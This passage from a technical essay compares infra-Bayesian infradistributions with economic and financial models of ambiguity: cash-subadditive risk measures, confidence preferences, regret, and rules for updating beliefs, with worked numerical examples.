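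But an infradistribution must also have compact almost-support, which excludes some risk measures that are continuous from above, such as the worst-case rule on the whole numbers. A stronger condition in finance comes closer to Appel's and also excludes that rule. It requires that for each number r, the probabilities with penalty at most r form a compact set. *Robust expected utility maximization with medial limits* (2017) proves this property for a class of functionals on continuous payoffs. *Semistatic robust utility indifference valuation and robust integral functionals* (2024) notes that on a Polish space, a compact set of probabilities must be *tight*, meaning that for every ε > 0, there is one compact set of states to which all these probabilities assign at least 1 − ε.

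The compact set of states may therefore depend on r. Appel's condition requires a single compact set that works for all probabilities with a finite penalty, however large. In terms of payoffs, *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (2015) uses a tightness condition that lets the compact sets vary with the size of the payoff. The paper describes this condition as slightly weaker than the one in Föllmer and Schied's textbook. Appel requires the same compact set to work for payoffs of every size, with an error proportional to the size. For a coherent risk measure or a crisp infradistribution, every finite penalty is zero, so the distinction disappears.

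It does not disappear for multiplier preferences. Let the reference probability be a standard normal distribution on the real line, with θ = 1. The probability of a state outside the interval from −5 to 5 is about 6 in 10 million. Consider a payoff that is zero on the interval and falls steeply to a constant loss just outside it. A loss of 1 lowers the value by about a millionth, but a loss of 100 lowers it by about 86. For any bounded interval, a large enough loss outside it lowers the value by almost the full amount, because relative entropy gives a finite penalty to distributions concentrated arbitrarily far from zero. So this multiplier preference and the entropic risk measure with the same reference probability fail Appel's condition, even though both are constant-additive and meet the condition used in finance.

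Hansen and Sargent's constraint preferences meet the condition because their credal set contains only distributions within a fixed relative entropy of the reference, and that set is tight. Average Value at Risk also meets it. Every distribution in its credal set gives an event at most 1/λ times its reference probability, where λ is now the level of the risk measure, so one large enough interval contains nearly all the probability under every distribution in the set.

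If an agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, discarding every distribution whose penalty exceeds 1 does not change its multiplier preference. The value of a payoff in this range is at most 1, so no discarded distribution could attain the minimum. The remaining distributions form a tight set, so they define an infradistribution. It differs from the original functional only on payoffs outside this range, which the agent never faces.

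## When adding a constant does not simply shift the value

Variational preferences and convex risk measures match only those infradistributions whose minimal a-measures all have λ = 1. In general, an a-measure (λμ, b) assigns a payoff f the value λE_μ[f] + b. Adding k to f in every state raises this value by λk, so a sure gain of k may be worth more or less than k. For example, if the minimal a-measures are (μ, 0) and (0.9μ, 0.1) for a single distribution μ, a payoff with expectation t under μ has the value min(t, 0.9t + 0.1). A sure 1 is then worth 1, but a sure 2 is worth only 1.9. Economists and financial mathematicians have also studied functionals of this kind, for reasons unrelated to learning agents.

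### Uncertain interest rates

A supervisor collects capital today against a position that pays out later. Cash additivity assumes that the bank has already converted the position into today's money. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, objected that this conversion hides interest-rate risk and is impossible if the discount factor is ambiguous.

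Suppose one unit of money at the end of the period is worth D today, where D lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the state. If ρ is a convex risk measure for amounts in today's money, the capital needed for a future position X is R(X) = ρ(DX). An extra k at the end of the period then reduces this capital by at most k:

R(X + k) = ρ(DX + Dk) ≥ ρ(DX + k) = R(X) − k.

El Karoui and Ravanelli call a convex, nonincreasing functional with this property a *cash-subadditive* risk measure. They proved that

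R(X) = sup over m of (m(−X) − α(m)),

where m ranges over measures with total weight between 0 and 1. With the sign reversed, m = λμ and α(m) = b, this is the formula for a set of a-measures with λ ≤ 1. They read λ as a discount factor.

With finitely many states, every infradistribution with λ ≤ 1 at all its minimal points is therefore a cash-subadditive risk measure with the sign reversed. The converse fails because an infradistribution values a sure 1 at 1, while a future unit is usually worth less than that today. Suppose the supervisor trusts a probability P but knows only that the discount factor lies between 0.90 and 0.95. In the worst case, a sure gain of 100 is worth 90 and a sure loss of 100 costs 95. Dividing all values by 0.9 makes a sure 1 worth 1 again, but λ then ranges from 1 to about 1.06.

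Every infradistribution h is Lipschitz with some constant L, so h/L changes by at most k when a payoff changes by k. With finitely many states, −h/L is therefore a cash-subadditive risk measure. Conversely, normalisation turns each cash-subadditive risk measure into an infradistribution, provided that a sure 1 needs less capital than a sure 0. One of El Karoui and Ravanelli's examples does not meet this condition. It measures a firm's insolvency risk by the discounted expectation of its losses, which is the price of a put option with strike price zero. Gains do not affect this measure, so a sure 1 and a sure 0 have the same value and we cannot normalise.

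El Karoui and Ravanelli also found a way to restore cash additivity. They add one state, in which the counterparty defaults, and let a position pay X without a default and a fixed amount x with one. The functional

ρ̂(X, x) = R(X − x) − x

is cash-additive, because adding k to both X and x leaves X − x unchanged. Setting x = 0 recovers R. A measure of total weight λ on the original states becomes a probability distribution that gives default the remaining 1 − λ. From this angle, R fails to be cash-additive only because the "constant" added to X is not paid in every state.

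Another remedy is to describe positions in more detail. *Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows* (Acciaio, Föllmer and Penner, 2012) applies convex risk measures to whole streams of payments, so the timing of each payment counts as well as its size. The dual description separates ambiguity about the model from ambiguity about discounting.

### Dividing by a confidence level

A homogeneous infradistribution has b = 0 at every minimal point, and normalisation then requires λ ≥ 1. Its closest relative in economics comes from Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*. Their decision-maker has a *confidence function* φ, which gives each probability a number between 0 and 1, and ranks acts by

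J(f) = min over p with φ(p) ≥ α₀ of Eₚ[u(f)]/φ(p).

At least one probability distribution has confidence 1, and the decision-maker ignores any distribution with confidence below the threshold α₀ > 0. The worst outcome has utility 0, so utilities are never negative. Dividing an expected utility by a low confidence therefore raises it, so a distribution that the decision-maker barely trusts rarely determines the minimum.

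On nonnegative payoffs with finitely many states, these functionals are exactly the homogeneous infradistributions, with λ = 1/φ(p). The threshold limits λ to at most 1/α₀, which is Appel's Lipschitz condition. The interpretations are also similar. Kosoy took 1/λ as the degree to which a distribution belongs to a fuzzy set, and *On the Confidence Preferences Model* (Chateauneuf and Faro, 2011) describes beliefs as a fuzzy set of priors. However, the degrees have no fixed scale, because replacing every confidence with its square root and dividing by φ² instead of φ leaves all choices unchanged.

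This theory and the variational one each keep a different part of certainty independence. Chateauneuf and Faro wanted to allow for someone who is indifferent between a sure 2 and an act paying 1 or 4, but who prefers an even mixture of the two, paying 1.5 or 3, to either. Certainty independence forbids this, so they require only that someone indifferent between two acts remain indifferent when both are mixed with the worst outcome in the same proportion, whatever that proportion is. Someone who also satisfies weak certainty independence has maxmin preferences, just as an infradistribution that is both homogeneous and constant-additive is crisp. Under a further axiom of the confidence model, adding k raises the value by at most k/α₀.

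Their treatment of Ellsberg's unknown urn shows how a bet's value changes when its owner becomes richer. Let q be the chance of red and φ = 4q(1 − q), which is 1 at q = 0.5 and 0 at q = 0 and q = 1. With α₀ = 0.64, q can range from 0.2 to 0.8. A bet with utility 1 on red and 0 on black is worth 0.2/0.64 = 0.3125, compared with 0.2 under maxmin over the same range. The table gives the values after adding a constant to both payoffs.

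| Utility on black and red | Minimising q | Confidence | Value | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.313 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.414 | 0.971 | 1.457 | 1.5 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.487 | 0.999 | 9.493 | 9.5 |

A sure 0.4 is better than the first bet, but a sure 1.4 is worse than the second. The zero point of utility therefore affects choice. In expected utility theory and for variational preferences, we can add a constant to u without changing any preference. Chateauneuf and Faro note that in the confidence model we can only multiply u by a positive constant, unless the preference is maxmin. The worst outcome must have utility zero.

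A choice observer can recover a confidence function much as they would recover a penalty, with a ratio in place of a difference. The largest confidence that fits the choices is

φ*(p) = inf over f of Eₚ[u(f)]/u(x_f),

where x_f is the certainty equivalent of f. For a maxmin decision-maker who lets P(red) range from 0.4 to 0.6, this formula gives P(red) = 0.2 a confidence of 1/2. The confidence has no effect on choice, since a bet on red then contributes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is its maxmin value anyway. As with bounded utilities and finite penalties, a positive confidence does not show that the person takes the distribution seriously.

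The match fails when payoffs can be negative. Suppose a payoff has expectation −10 under a distribution with confidence 1/2. A homogeneous infradistribution multiplies this by λ = 2 to get −20, so a loss counts for more under a less trusted distribution. In their closing remarks, Chateauneuf and Faro suggest multiplying losses by the confidence instead, which gives −5. Each term in the minimum is then steeper for gains than for losses, so it is neither linear nor concave.

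### Measuring from the best outcome

Cohomogeneous infradistributions have λ + b = 1 at every minimal point. Since b is never negative, λ cannot exceed 1, and

h(f) = min (λE_μ[f] + 1 − λ) = 1 − max λE_μ[1 − f].

The payoff f falls short of 1 by 1 − f. The agent multiplies the expected shortfall under each distribution by λ and minimises the largest result.

In computer science, Halpern and Leung (2013) applied a rule of this form to *regret* in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. Regret here is the difference between the best payoff available in a state and the payoff received. They give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1, and choose the option whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. In their example, a delivery robot has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake, which the client will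 tolerate, or ten, which is too many.

| Option | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Regret, 1 broken | Regret, 10 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

If both hypotheses have weight 1, checking is best, with a regret of 4,999. If the weight on ten broken cupcakes drops below 0.4999, the weighted regret of continuing is less than 4,999, so the robot should continue.

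When the best available payoff is 1 in every state, regret is 1 − f, and Halpern and Leung's rule picks the same options as a cohomogeneous infradistribution whose λs are the weights. A choice between betting on red and betting on black, each for a prize of 1, satisfies this condition because one of the bets always wins. The robot's choice doesn't, because the best payoff is 10,000 in one state and 0 in the other. Regret also depends on which options are available, so adding one can change how the rule ranks two others. An infradistribution gives each payoff a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

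We can remove the menu by setting the utility of the best outcome to 0, so that all utilities are zero or negative, and multiplying each expected utility by a confidence. This mirrors the confidence model, and much the same axioms characterise it, with a best outcome in place of the worst one. It is also equivalent to the default model if default pays 1 instead of nothing, so that a position is worth λE_μ[f] + (1 − λ) under each distribution μ.

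### Concave and quasiconcave values

All the classes of preferences so far satisfy uncertainty aversion, the preference for mixtures of equally good acts. With the other standard axioms, this makes the value *quasiconcave*, meaning that a mixture is never worse than the worse of its two components. Concavity is stronger and requires an even mixture to be worth at least the average of its components' values. For variational preferences, quasiconcavity and constant additivity together imply concavity.

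When adding a constant does not simply shift the value, a mixture of two payoffs can be worth more than the worse one but less than the average of their values. Suppose a payoff gives x in state 0 and y in state 1, and its value is the smaller of (x + y)/2 and ψ(x), where ψ(x) = x up to 10 and 3x − 20 above 10. Someone with these values usually treats the two states as equally likely but worries that state 0 is certain, and the worry fades once state 0 pays more than 10. A sure k is always worth k. The payoff (5, 100) is worth 5 and (15, 100) is worth 25. Their even mixture, (10, 100), is worth 10, which is above 5 but below the average of 15.

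In 2011 Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Luigi Montrucchio characterised the whole quasiconcave class as *uncertainty averse preferences*. They keep independence for constant acts only, and the value becomes

V(f) = inf over p of G(Eₚ[u(f)], p),

where G increases with expected utility. Variational preferences have G(t, p) = t + c(p), and confidence preferences have G(t, p) = t/φ(p). For an infradistribution, G(t, μ) is the smallest λt + b among its a-measures with distribution μ. So every infradistribution describes an uncertainty averse preference, as long as larger sure payoffs always have higher values.

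Some rankings that look too irregular for an infradistribution do have one. In the example with ψ, shrink all values above 10 to a third of their distance from 10. The ranking stays the same, and the new value is the smallest of

- (x + y)/2,
- (x + y)/6 + 20/3,
- x.

These are three a-measures, with λ equal to 1, 1/3 and 1, and their lower envelope is concave and normalised. However, if the indifference curves are straight lines whose direction turns steadily from one to the next, the value is quasiconcave but no increasing rescaling makes it concave.

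The same choice arises in finance. Quasi-convexity is the natural way to require that diversification never make a position riskier than its worst component, and under cash additivity it implies convexity. *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity* (2021) notes that researchers have usually studied cash subadditivity together with quasi-convexity, just as cash additivity is paired with convexity. El Karoui and Ravanelli assumed convexity itself, which is why their class closely fits infradistributions.

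### Growing bolder with wealth

The most familiar objection to constant additivity concerns wealth. Xue imagines someone who may win or lose $500 with unknown odds. This person would probably pay more for insurance with $550 in the bank than with $50,000. Ordinary risk aversion, represented by a curved utility function, can explain some of this difference, but constant additivity does not allow ambiguity aversion to fall with wealth as well.

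Xue's axiom is one-sided. If an uncertain act is at least as good as a constant one, it remains so after the same improvement to both in every state. The resulting formula is

V(f) = min over p of (Eₚ[u(f)] + c(Eₚ[u(f)], p)),

where the penalty c can rise with expected utility but cannot fall. Xue also shows how far wealth can take a person. Let B contain the probabilities whose penalty is zero at every utility level, and C those whose penalty is finite at some level. An act's value always lies between its worst expected utility over C and its worst over the smaller set B. The same improvement in every state can narrow the gap between the value and the worst case over B, but never widens it. If ambiguity aversion is constant, the gap stays the same.

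In Xue's version of the three-colour urn, 33 balls are red and the other 67 are black or yellow. A bet pays $100 if its colour is drawn, plus $t whatever the colour. If utility is linear in money, a person with constant ambiguity aversion who prefers red to black at one value of t must prefer red at every value. Xue's axiom permits the person to switch to black when t is above some threshold.

A confidence preference produces such a switch. Let β be the chance of black, and let the confidence φ be proportional to β(0.67 − β), scaled to equal 1 at β = 0.335. Betting on red is worth 33 + t. With a confidence threshold of 0.1, betting on black is worth about 17 at t = 0, so red is better. As t grows, the value of black approaches 33.5 + t, and it overtakes red at about t = 528. In Xue's terms, the penalty is (1/φ − 1) times expected utility, so the penalty on an unlikely urn grows with the total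 at stake.

λ alone is a poor guide to this behaviour. The three a-measures that replaced ψ all have λ ≤ 1, so adding a constant never raises the value by more than that constant. Yet the person they describe becomes bolder with wealth. The payoff (5, 100) is as good as a sure 5, but adding 10 in both states makes it as good as a sure 25. The functional's value does not show this because the functional also undervalues sure payoffs above 10. If the functional assigns the value k to every sure payoff k ≥ 0, then every λ is at least 1, and on nonnegative payoffs the person can only become bolder.

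### Same ranking, different averages

An economist who observes only choices does not need to distinguish between two functionals that rank all payoffs alike. For example, the minimum over the a-measures (μ, 0) and (0.9μ, 0.1) ranks payoffs exactly as μ does, since min(t, 0.9t + 0.1) increases with t = μ(f). An infra-Bayesian agent must distinguish between such functionals because it averages the values of several hypotheses, Σ ζᵢ hᵢ(f).

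The effect can appear even if payoffs stay between 0 and 1. Suppose one hypothesis makes red certain, another makes black certain, and the prior gives each probability 1/2. Action A pays 1 on red and 0 on black, and action B pays 1/3 on red and 1/2 on black. With ordinary expectations, A is worth 0.5 and B about 0.42. Now replace the red hypothesis with the a-measures (2μ, 0) and (½μ, ½), where μ makes red certain. A payoff of t on red is then worth min(2t, t/2 + 1/2), which leaves the values of 0 and 1 unchanged but raises the value of 1/3 to 2/3. B is now worth about 0.58 and A is still worth 0.5, so the agent switches to B, although the ranking of payoffs under each hypothesis is the same as before.

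Under constant additivity, a payoff that is exactly as good as a sure k must have the value k, so the ranking determines the whole functional. But this argument requires only that a sure k has the value k. Confidence preferences meet this condition for all nonnegative k, and so do some infradistributions on [0, 1] that are not constant-additive.

The same weaker condition also answers a second argument, which is about combining beliefs. Suppose an agent has a belief about one variable and, for each value of that variable, a belief about a second. If a payoff depends only on the first variable, each belief about the second variable evaluates a constant. If such a belief valued a sure payoff of 2 at 1.9, it would change the value of a bet that doesn't depend on the second variable.

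Full constant additivity removes the dependence on where zero utility is set. This matters most for an ordinary decision-maker, whose utilities have no natural zero and may have no lower limit. The case for requiring it is weaker where there is a worst outcome, as Chateauneuf and Faro assume, or where utility runs from 0 to 1, as in the original version of infradistributions. In finance, the property follows from the meaning of capital when a safe asset has a known return, and fails when the return is not known. An infra-Bayesian agent that updates on observations cannot require the property, because conditioning can produce a-measures with λ ≠ 1 even from a credal set.

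## Updating when the outcomes that did not happen still matter

A Bayesian who learns that an event A has happened can ignore the payoffs outside A. If two plans differ only inside A, those payoffs add the same amount to both expected values, so dropping them doesn't change which plan is better. Someone who uses a worst case over several distributions can't simply drop them, because they help determine which distribution is worst.

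### How conditioning can reverse a plan

The most direct way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, which economists call *full Bayesian updating*. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, gave axioms for it and argued that it suits a cautious person, who would reject a distribution only if sure it is wrong.

Suppose there are three states, a, b and c, and the credal set consists of all mixtures of the priors (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). An agent can take a bet that pays 1.2 in state a or a bet that pays 1 in state b. Neither pays anything in the other states. The worst-case expected payoff is 0.12 for the bet on a and 0.2 for the bet on b, so the agent plans to bet on b.

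The agent now learns that the state is not c. Conditioning turns the priors into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The bet on a is now worth 0.3 and the bet on b is worth 0.25, so the agent switches to the bet on a, even though neither bet paid anything in c. This happens because a different prior determines the value of each bet. The second prior is the worst for the bet on a, and conditioning multiplies its remaining probabilities by 2.5, because it gave the observation a probability of 0.4. The first prior is the worst for the bet on b, and conditioning multiplies its remaining probabilities by only 1.25.

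Before the news arrives, the agent values the planned bet at 0.2 and the bet it will switch to after hearing the news at 0.12. It would therefore give up as much as 0.08 to avoid the news.

*Dynamic consistency* rules this out. Under the definition in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007), a plan that is the best available before A is observed must afterwards be at least as good as every available plan with the same payoffs outside A. The definition compares only these plans because once A has happened, nearly everyone would rather have bet everything on A, which is no sign of inconsistency.

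Hanany and Klibanoff illustrate the problem with a version of Ellsberg's urn. It holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow, with between 30 and 50 red. Someone with this credal set prefers a bet on black to a bet on red if yellow pays nothing, but prefers red to black if yellow also wins. If the person instead chooses after hearing that the drawn ball is not yellow, the choice in both versions is between black and red. An updating rule that depends only on what can still happen must give the same choice in both, so it reverses one of the two original preferences. Full Bayesian updating values black at 4/9 and red at 3/7, so it reverses the second.

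Maxmin preferences avoid reversals under full Bayesian updating if the credal set is "rectangular", as *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) recalls, but rectangularity is a strong restriction.

### Filling in the missing payoffs

In Savage's theory, one compares two acts given an event A by assigning them the same payoffs outside A and using the preference held before learning A. Under the sure-thing principle, the choice of these payoffs doesn't affect the comparison. Without that principle, the choice can affect it, so one has to decide which payoffs to use.

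Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, built a family of update rules on this choice. Let g be a fixed act, and write fAg for the act that agrees with f inside A and with g outside it. Then

f is at least as good as f′ given A exactly when fAg is at least as good as f′Ag beforehand.

If g gives the plan's actual payoffs outside A, the agent is dynamically consistent. It compares the same pairs of acts before and after the observation, so its ranking of them cannot change.

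If both bets in the three-state example now pay 1, conditioning each prior gives them the same value, 0.25. Before the update, the bets on a and b are worth 0.1 and 0.2 if c pays nothing, and 0.7 and 0.4 if c pays 1. The bet on a becomes better when c pays more than 0.25, because a higher payoff in c makes the second prior, under which c is likely and a is not, less bad for the agent.

An agent that fills in the wrong payoffs can still reverse a plan. If c pays nothing but the agent fills in 1, it will drop its planned bet on b. In *The Ex-Ante Non-Optimality of the Dempster-Schafer Updating Rule for Ambiguous Beliefs*, Dow and Werlang (1992) raised this type of objection to the rule that always fills in the best payoff.

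### Off-history utility

Infra-Bayesians call g the *off-history utility*. Their updated belief is

h(f | A, g) = (h(fAg) − h(0Ag)) / (h(1Ag) − h(0Ag)).

This is the normalisation from before, applied to the functional h(fAg). If h is an ordinary expectation, g cancels and Bayes' rule remains.

We can also carry out the update on each a-measure separately:

1. Restrict the measure to A.
2. Add the value that g had under the discarded part of the measure to the constant.
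3. Subtract the smallest resulting constant in the set from every constant.
4. Divide everything by the value that a sure 1 now has.

With g = 1 in the example, the first prior becomes (0.6, 0.2; 0.2), where the last number is the constant, and the second becomes (0.1, 0.3; 0.6). Subtracting 0.2 from each constant leaves (0.6, 0.2; 0) and (0.1, 0.3; 0.4). A sure 1 is worth 0.8 under both, so the final a-measures are

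(0.75, 0.25; 0) and (0.125, 0.375; 0.5).

The bet on a is worth min(0.75, 0.625) = 0.625, and the bet on b is worth min(0.25, 0.875) = 0.25.

With g = 0, nothing moves into the constants. A sure 1 is worth 0.8 under the first restricted measure and 0.4 under the second, so we divide by 0.4 and get

(1.5, 0.5; 0) and (0.25, 0.75; 0).

Now the bet on a is worth 0.25 and the bet on b is worth 0.5.

Neither updated belief is crisp, although the agent started with a crisp one. With g = 0, the scale factors λ are 2 and 1 and the constants are zero, so the belief is homogeneous. With g = 1, each λ and its constant add up to 1, so the belief is cohomogeneous. The same holds for any credal set, so both classes arise naturally from updating crisp beliefs. Intermediate payoffs give beliefs in neither class. For g = 1/2, the a-measures are (1, 1/3; 0) and (1/6, 1/2; 1/3). The first violates the cohomogeneous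 condition, and the second violates the homogeneous one.

### The best payoff and maximum likelihood

Gilboa and Schmeidler paid special attention to the rule that fills in the best possible payoff for outcomes outside A. Pires reports that they interpreted this rule as pessimistic, because the person is disappointed that A occurred when something better would have happened otherwise. Gilboa and Schmeidler also linked the rule to two older ones.

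The first, *maximum-likelihood updating*, keeps only the distributions that gave A the highest probability and conditions them on A. In the example it keeps the first prior, so the bet on a is worth 0.75 and the bet on b is worth 0.25.

The second is the *Dempster–Shafer rule*, which updates a *capacity* ν. A capacity gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of separate events need not add up. The rule, in the form given by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, assigns an event B inside A the weight

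(ν(B or not A) − ν(not A)) / (1 − ν(not A)).

If ν gives each event its lowest probability in a credal set, the Dempster–Shafer rule agrees with the infra-Bayesian formula with g = 1 on all bets that pay 1 on an event B. In the example, the Dempster–Shafer weights of a and b are 0.625 and 0.25, as above. Eichberger and colleagues also discuss an "optimistic" rule, ν(B)/ν(A), which corresponds to g = 0 in the same way.

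Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that maximum likelihood updating coincides with the best-payoff rule for preferences that have both a maxmin form and a *Choquet* form, in which a capacity replaces the probabilities. Having both forms requires the credal set to contain every distribution that respects the lowest probability of each event, and those lowest probabilities to satisfy a convexity condition. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that the result does not extend to all maxmin preferences.

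The condition fails in our example too, since maximum likelihood values the bet on a at 0.75 rather than 0.625. The distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives every event at least its lowest probability under the two priors, but it is not a mixture of them. If we add it, along with (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and all mixtures, the condition holds. Maximum likelihood then keeps two distributions, which condition to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375), so the bets are worth 0.625 and 0.25. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the update with g = 1 gives the same credal set, so in this case a crisp belief stays crisp.

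Cheng attributes the failure to the best possible payoff being too low. In the original example, if the payoff filled in for state c is 1.25 or more, the first prior is the worst one for every payoff between 0 and 1 on the other states, and the result is maximum likelihood updating. An agent whose utility is capped at 1 cannot fill in a payoff that high.

Before conditioning, Cheng's own proposal moves every distribution a fraction α of the way towards those that gave A the highest probability, so α = 0 gives full Bayesian updating and α = 1 gives maximum likelihood updating. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) proposes another general framework, with the maxim that new information should make people give up only the conditional beliefs they hold with less confidence. The table compares the values of the two bets in the original example.

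| Update | Bet on a | Bet on b |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cheng's rule, α = 1/2 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| g = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| g = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| g = 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The first three rules don't use the payoff in c, and none of them favours b. If c pays nothing, b was the better bet beforehand. If g is constant and every distribution in the set gives A the same probability, all these rules lead to the same choices.

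### When the other outcomes are of no concern

Sometimes what would have happened outside A doesn't matter to an agent. Appel at first treated g = 0 as the natural setting for this case, because it most closely parallels ordinary probability, but later preferred g = 1.

Murphy picks the worst case for the agent, so if the outcomes outside A give zero utility, Murphy gains by making A unlikely. The agent's updated values then depend heavily on distributions under which A, the event it observed, was very unlikely. If the outcomes outside A give maximum utility, Murphy tries to avoid them and focuses on lowering the agent's utility inside A.

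The earlier hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 shows why the choice of g matters. Its credal set includes distributions under which the first bit is certainly 0. Suppose the first bit is 1. With g = 0, Murphy can choose one of those distributions and hold the agent to a value of zero whatever it does, so the denominator in the update formula is zero and the update is undefined. With g = 1, the result is the set of all sequences that start with 1 and have 0 at every even position. The update only removes the sequences that contradict the observation, as an agent with no interest in those sequences would expect.

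For a general credal set, the denominator is the lowest probability of A when g = 0 and the highest when g = 1. The update with g = 0 is therefore undefined if any distribution in the set gives A probability zero, whereas the update with g = 1 is undefined only if they all do.

The same denominators affect learning. Suppose the agent divides its prior equally between the vague hypothesis about even-numbered bits and a second hypothesis, which adds that the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses. With g = 1, each odd-numbered bit halves the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first, whatever the bit is. The vague hypothesis never loses weight for failing to predict something. This is a strange result for an agent that wants to learn, and a Bayesian would not accept it.

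### What the a-measures add

In 2020 Appel listed a dynamically consistent update rule among the parts of infra-Bayesianism that had not appeared elsewhere. Kosoy later wrote that the correct rule was already in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper. Kosoy said that they treated beliefs as rankings of actions, without a-measures or concave functionals, but that the result is equivalent. Kosoy considered the main novelty to be combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

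For a given g, the updated value of f is found by subtracting a constant from h(fAg) and dividing the result by a positive number, so the update ranks payoffs exactly as the 1993 rule does. A-measures still have some advantages, which Kosoy mentioned but did not list.

Updating an infradistribution always gives another infradistribution. Economists often want the updated preference to stay in the class they started with. *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang 2003) reports Gilboa and Schmeidler's finding that, for Choquet preferences, only two kinds of rule do this, and they fill in either the best or the worst payoff for the outcomes that did not happen. Infradistributions stay in their class for every choice of g, the function that fills in those payoffs. Observing A and then B, with the same g, also has the same effect as observing both at once. Maximum likelihood lacks this property.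 Suppose one prior gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 given A, while another gives them 0.8 and 0.9. After A, the rule discards the second prior for good, but if it had received both observations together, it would have discarded the first.

Another advantage is that the values are numbers, so the agent can average them over several hypotheses. Let Pᵢ be the denominator for hypothesis i. The update multiplies each prior weight ζᵢ by Pᵢ and rescales the weights to add up to 1, as Bayes' rule does with likelihoods. A ranking alone does not determine Pᵢ. Appel interprets Pᵢ as how much value is at stake inside A, given what happens outside A. The new weights can therefore depend on payoffs the agent can no longer receive. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to our two-prior credal set and to the single distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and then learns that the state is not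 c. The single distribution has P = 0.5 whatever g is. The credal set has P = 0.4 with g = 0 and P = 0.8 with g = 1, so its weight falls to 4/9 in the first case and rises to 8/13 in the second.

The formula also covers uncertain observations. If L(s) is the chance that state s produces the observation, we replace fAg with Lf + (1 − L)g. An economist could get the same result by including the observation in the state.

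### Plans that select the priors

Hanany and Klibanoff wanted dynamic consistency while keeping maxmin preferences. Their rules condition some priors on the observed event A and discard the rest. Which priors they keep depends on the plan and on the options that were available. The rules start with the priors under which the plan is at least as good as every available alternative with the same payoffs outside A. They condition at least one of these, and may also condition any other prior under which the plan's conditional expected payoff is at least as high as under one already selected.

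In their urn, someone who planned to bet on black because yellow pays nothing keeps the priors under which black is at least as likely as red, while someone who planned to bet on red because yellow also wins keeps those under which red is at least as likely as black. An even split between black and red belongs to both sets, so one update could serve both plans if these were the only bets available. Now add a hedge that pays 19/36 on black or red. The best plan in each version stays the same, but the first now requires an updated probability of black of at least 19/36 and the second requires one of at most 17/36, so no single credal set can support both.

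These rules secure dynamic consistency only in a weak sense. Return to the three states, let c pay nothing, and suppose the agent can divide a stake of 1, putting w on a and 1 − w on b. The value beforehand is

min(0.2 + 0.4w, 0.3 − 0.2w),

which is largest at w = 1/6. With g = 0, the infra-Bayesian update divides all of these values by 0.4, so 1/6 is still strictly the best stake. No credal set on a and b can give this result. For any such set, the value is a straight line in w up to 1/2 and another straight line from there on, so a unique best stake can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The most cautious of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keeps the distributions in which b has a probability between 1/2 and 3/4. Every w from 0 to 1/2 is then worth 1/2, and the agent has no reason to depart from its plan but no reason to keep to it either.

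They prove that this limitation is general. No rule that returns a credal set and leaves utility unchanged can satisfy any of three stronger requirements:

- the update preserves the whole ranking of available acts that agree with the plan outside A;
- the plan remains at least as good as the unavailable acts it beat before;
- a strict preference for the plan never turns into indifference.

The infra-Bayesian update meets all three if g is the plan's own payoff outside A, because it preserves the entire ranking of acts that share that payoff. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the result of the update need not be a credal set. The update also requires less information about the past, since it depends on g but not on which options were available.

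### Updating a penalty

For a variational preference, an update also has to say what happens to the penalty c(p). Pires's main axiom for full Bayesian updating suggests an answer. It states that if f is exactly as good as a sure v once A has happened, then getting f inside A and v outside it is exactly as good beforehand as a sure v. For a variational preference, this means that

v = min over p of (p(A)·Eₚ[f | A] + (1 − p(A))·v + c(p)).

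Solving for v gives

v = min over p of (Eₚ[f | A] + c(p)/p(A)),

provided that every distribution with zero penalty gives A a positive probability. So the update conditions each distribution and divides its penalty by the probability it gave to the observation. A penalty of 0.1 becomes 0.2 if that probability was 1/2, and 1 if it was 1/10. Distributions that made the observation unlikely therefore count for less. This does not happen to distributions with zero penalty, and so it does not happen in a credal set, where the formula reduces to full Bayesian updating.

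The updated preference is still variational, but it can reverse plans, since maxmin preferences are a special case and can do so. Filling in a fixed payoff g for the outcomes that did not happen prevents these reversals, but adding a constant to the payoff then no longer simply shifts the value, unless all the distributions that matter give A the same probability.

Multiplier preferences avoid the choice, because they obey the sure-thing principle. With reference probability q,

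h(fAg) = −θ ln(q(A)·E_q[exp(−f/θ) | A] + K),

where K depends on g but not on f. Whatever g is, the ranking after A is the multiplier ranking with the same θ and with q conditioned on A. The formula with divided penalties leads to the same ranking. The infra-Bayesian values do still vary with g, which matters if the agent averages them with the values of other hypotheses.

### Whether unrealised branches should count

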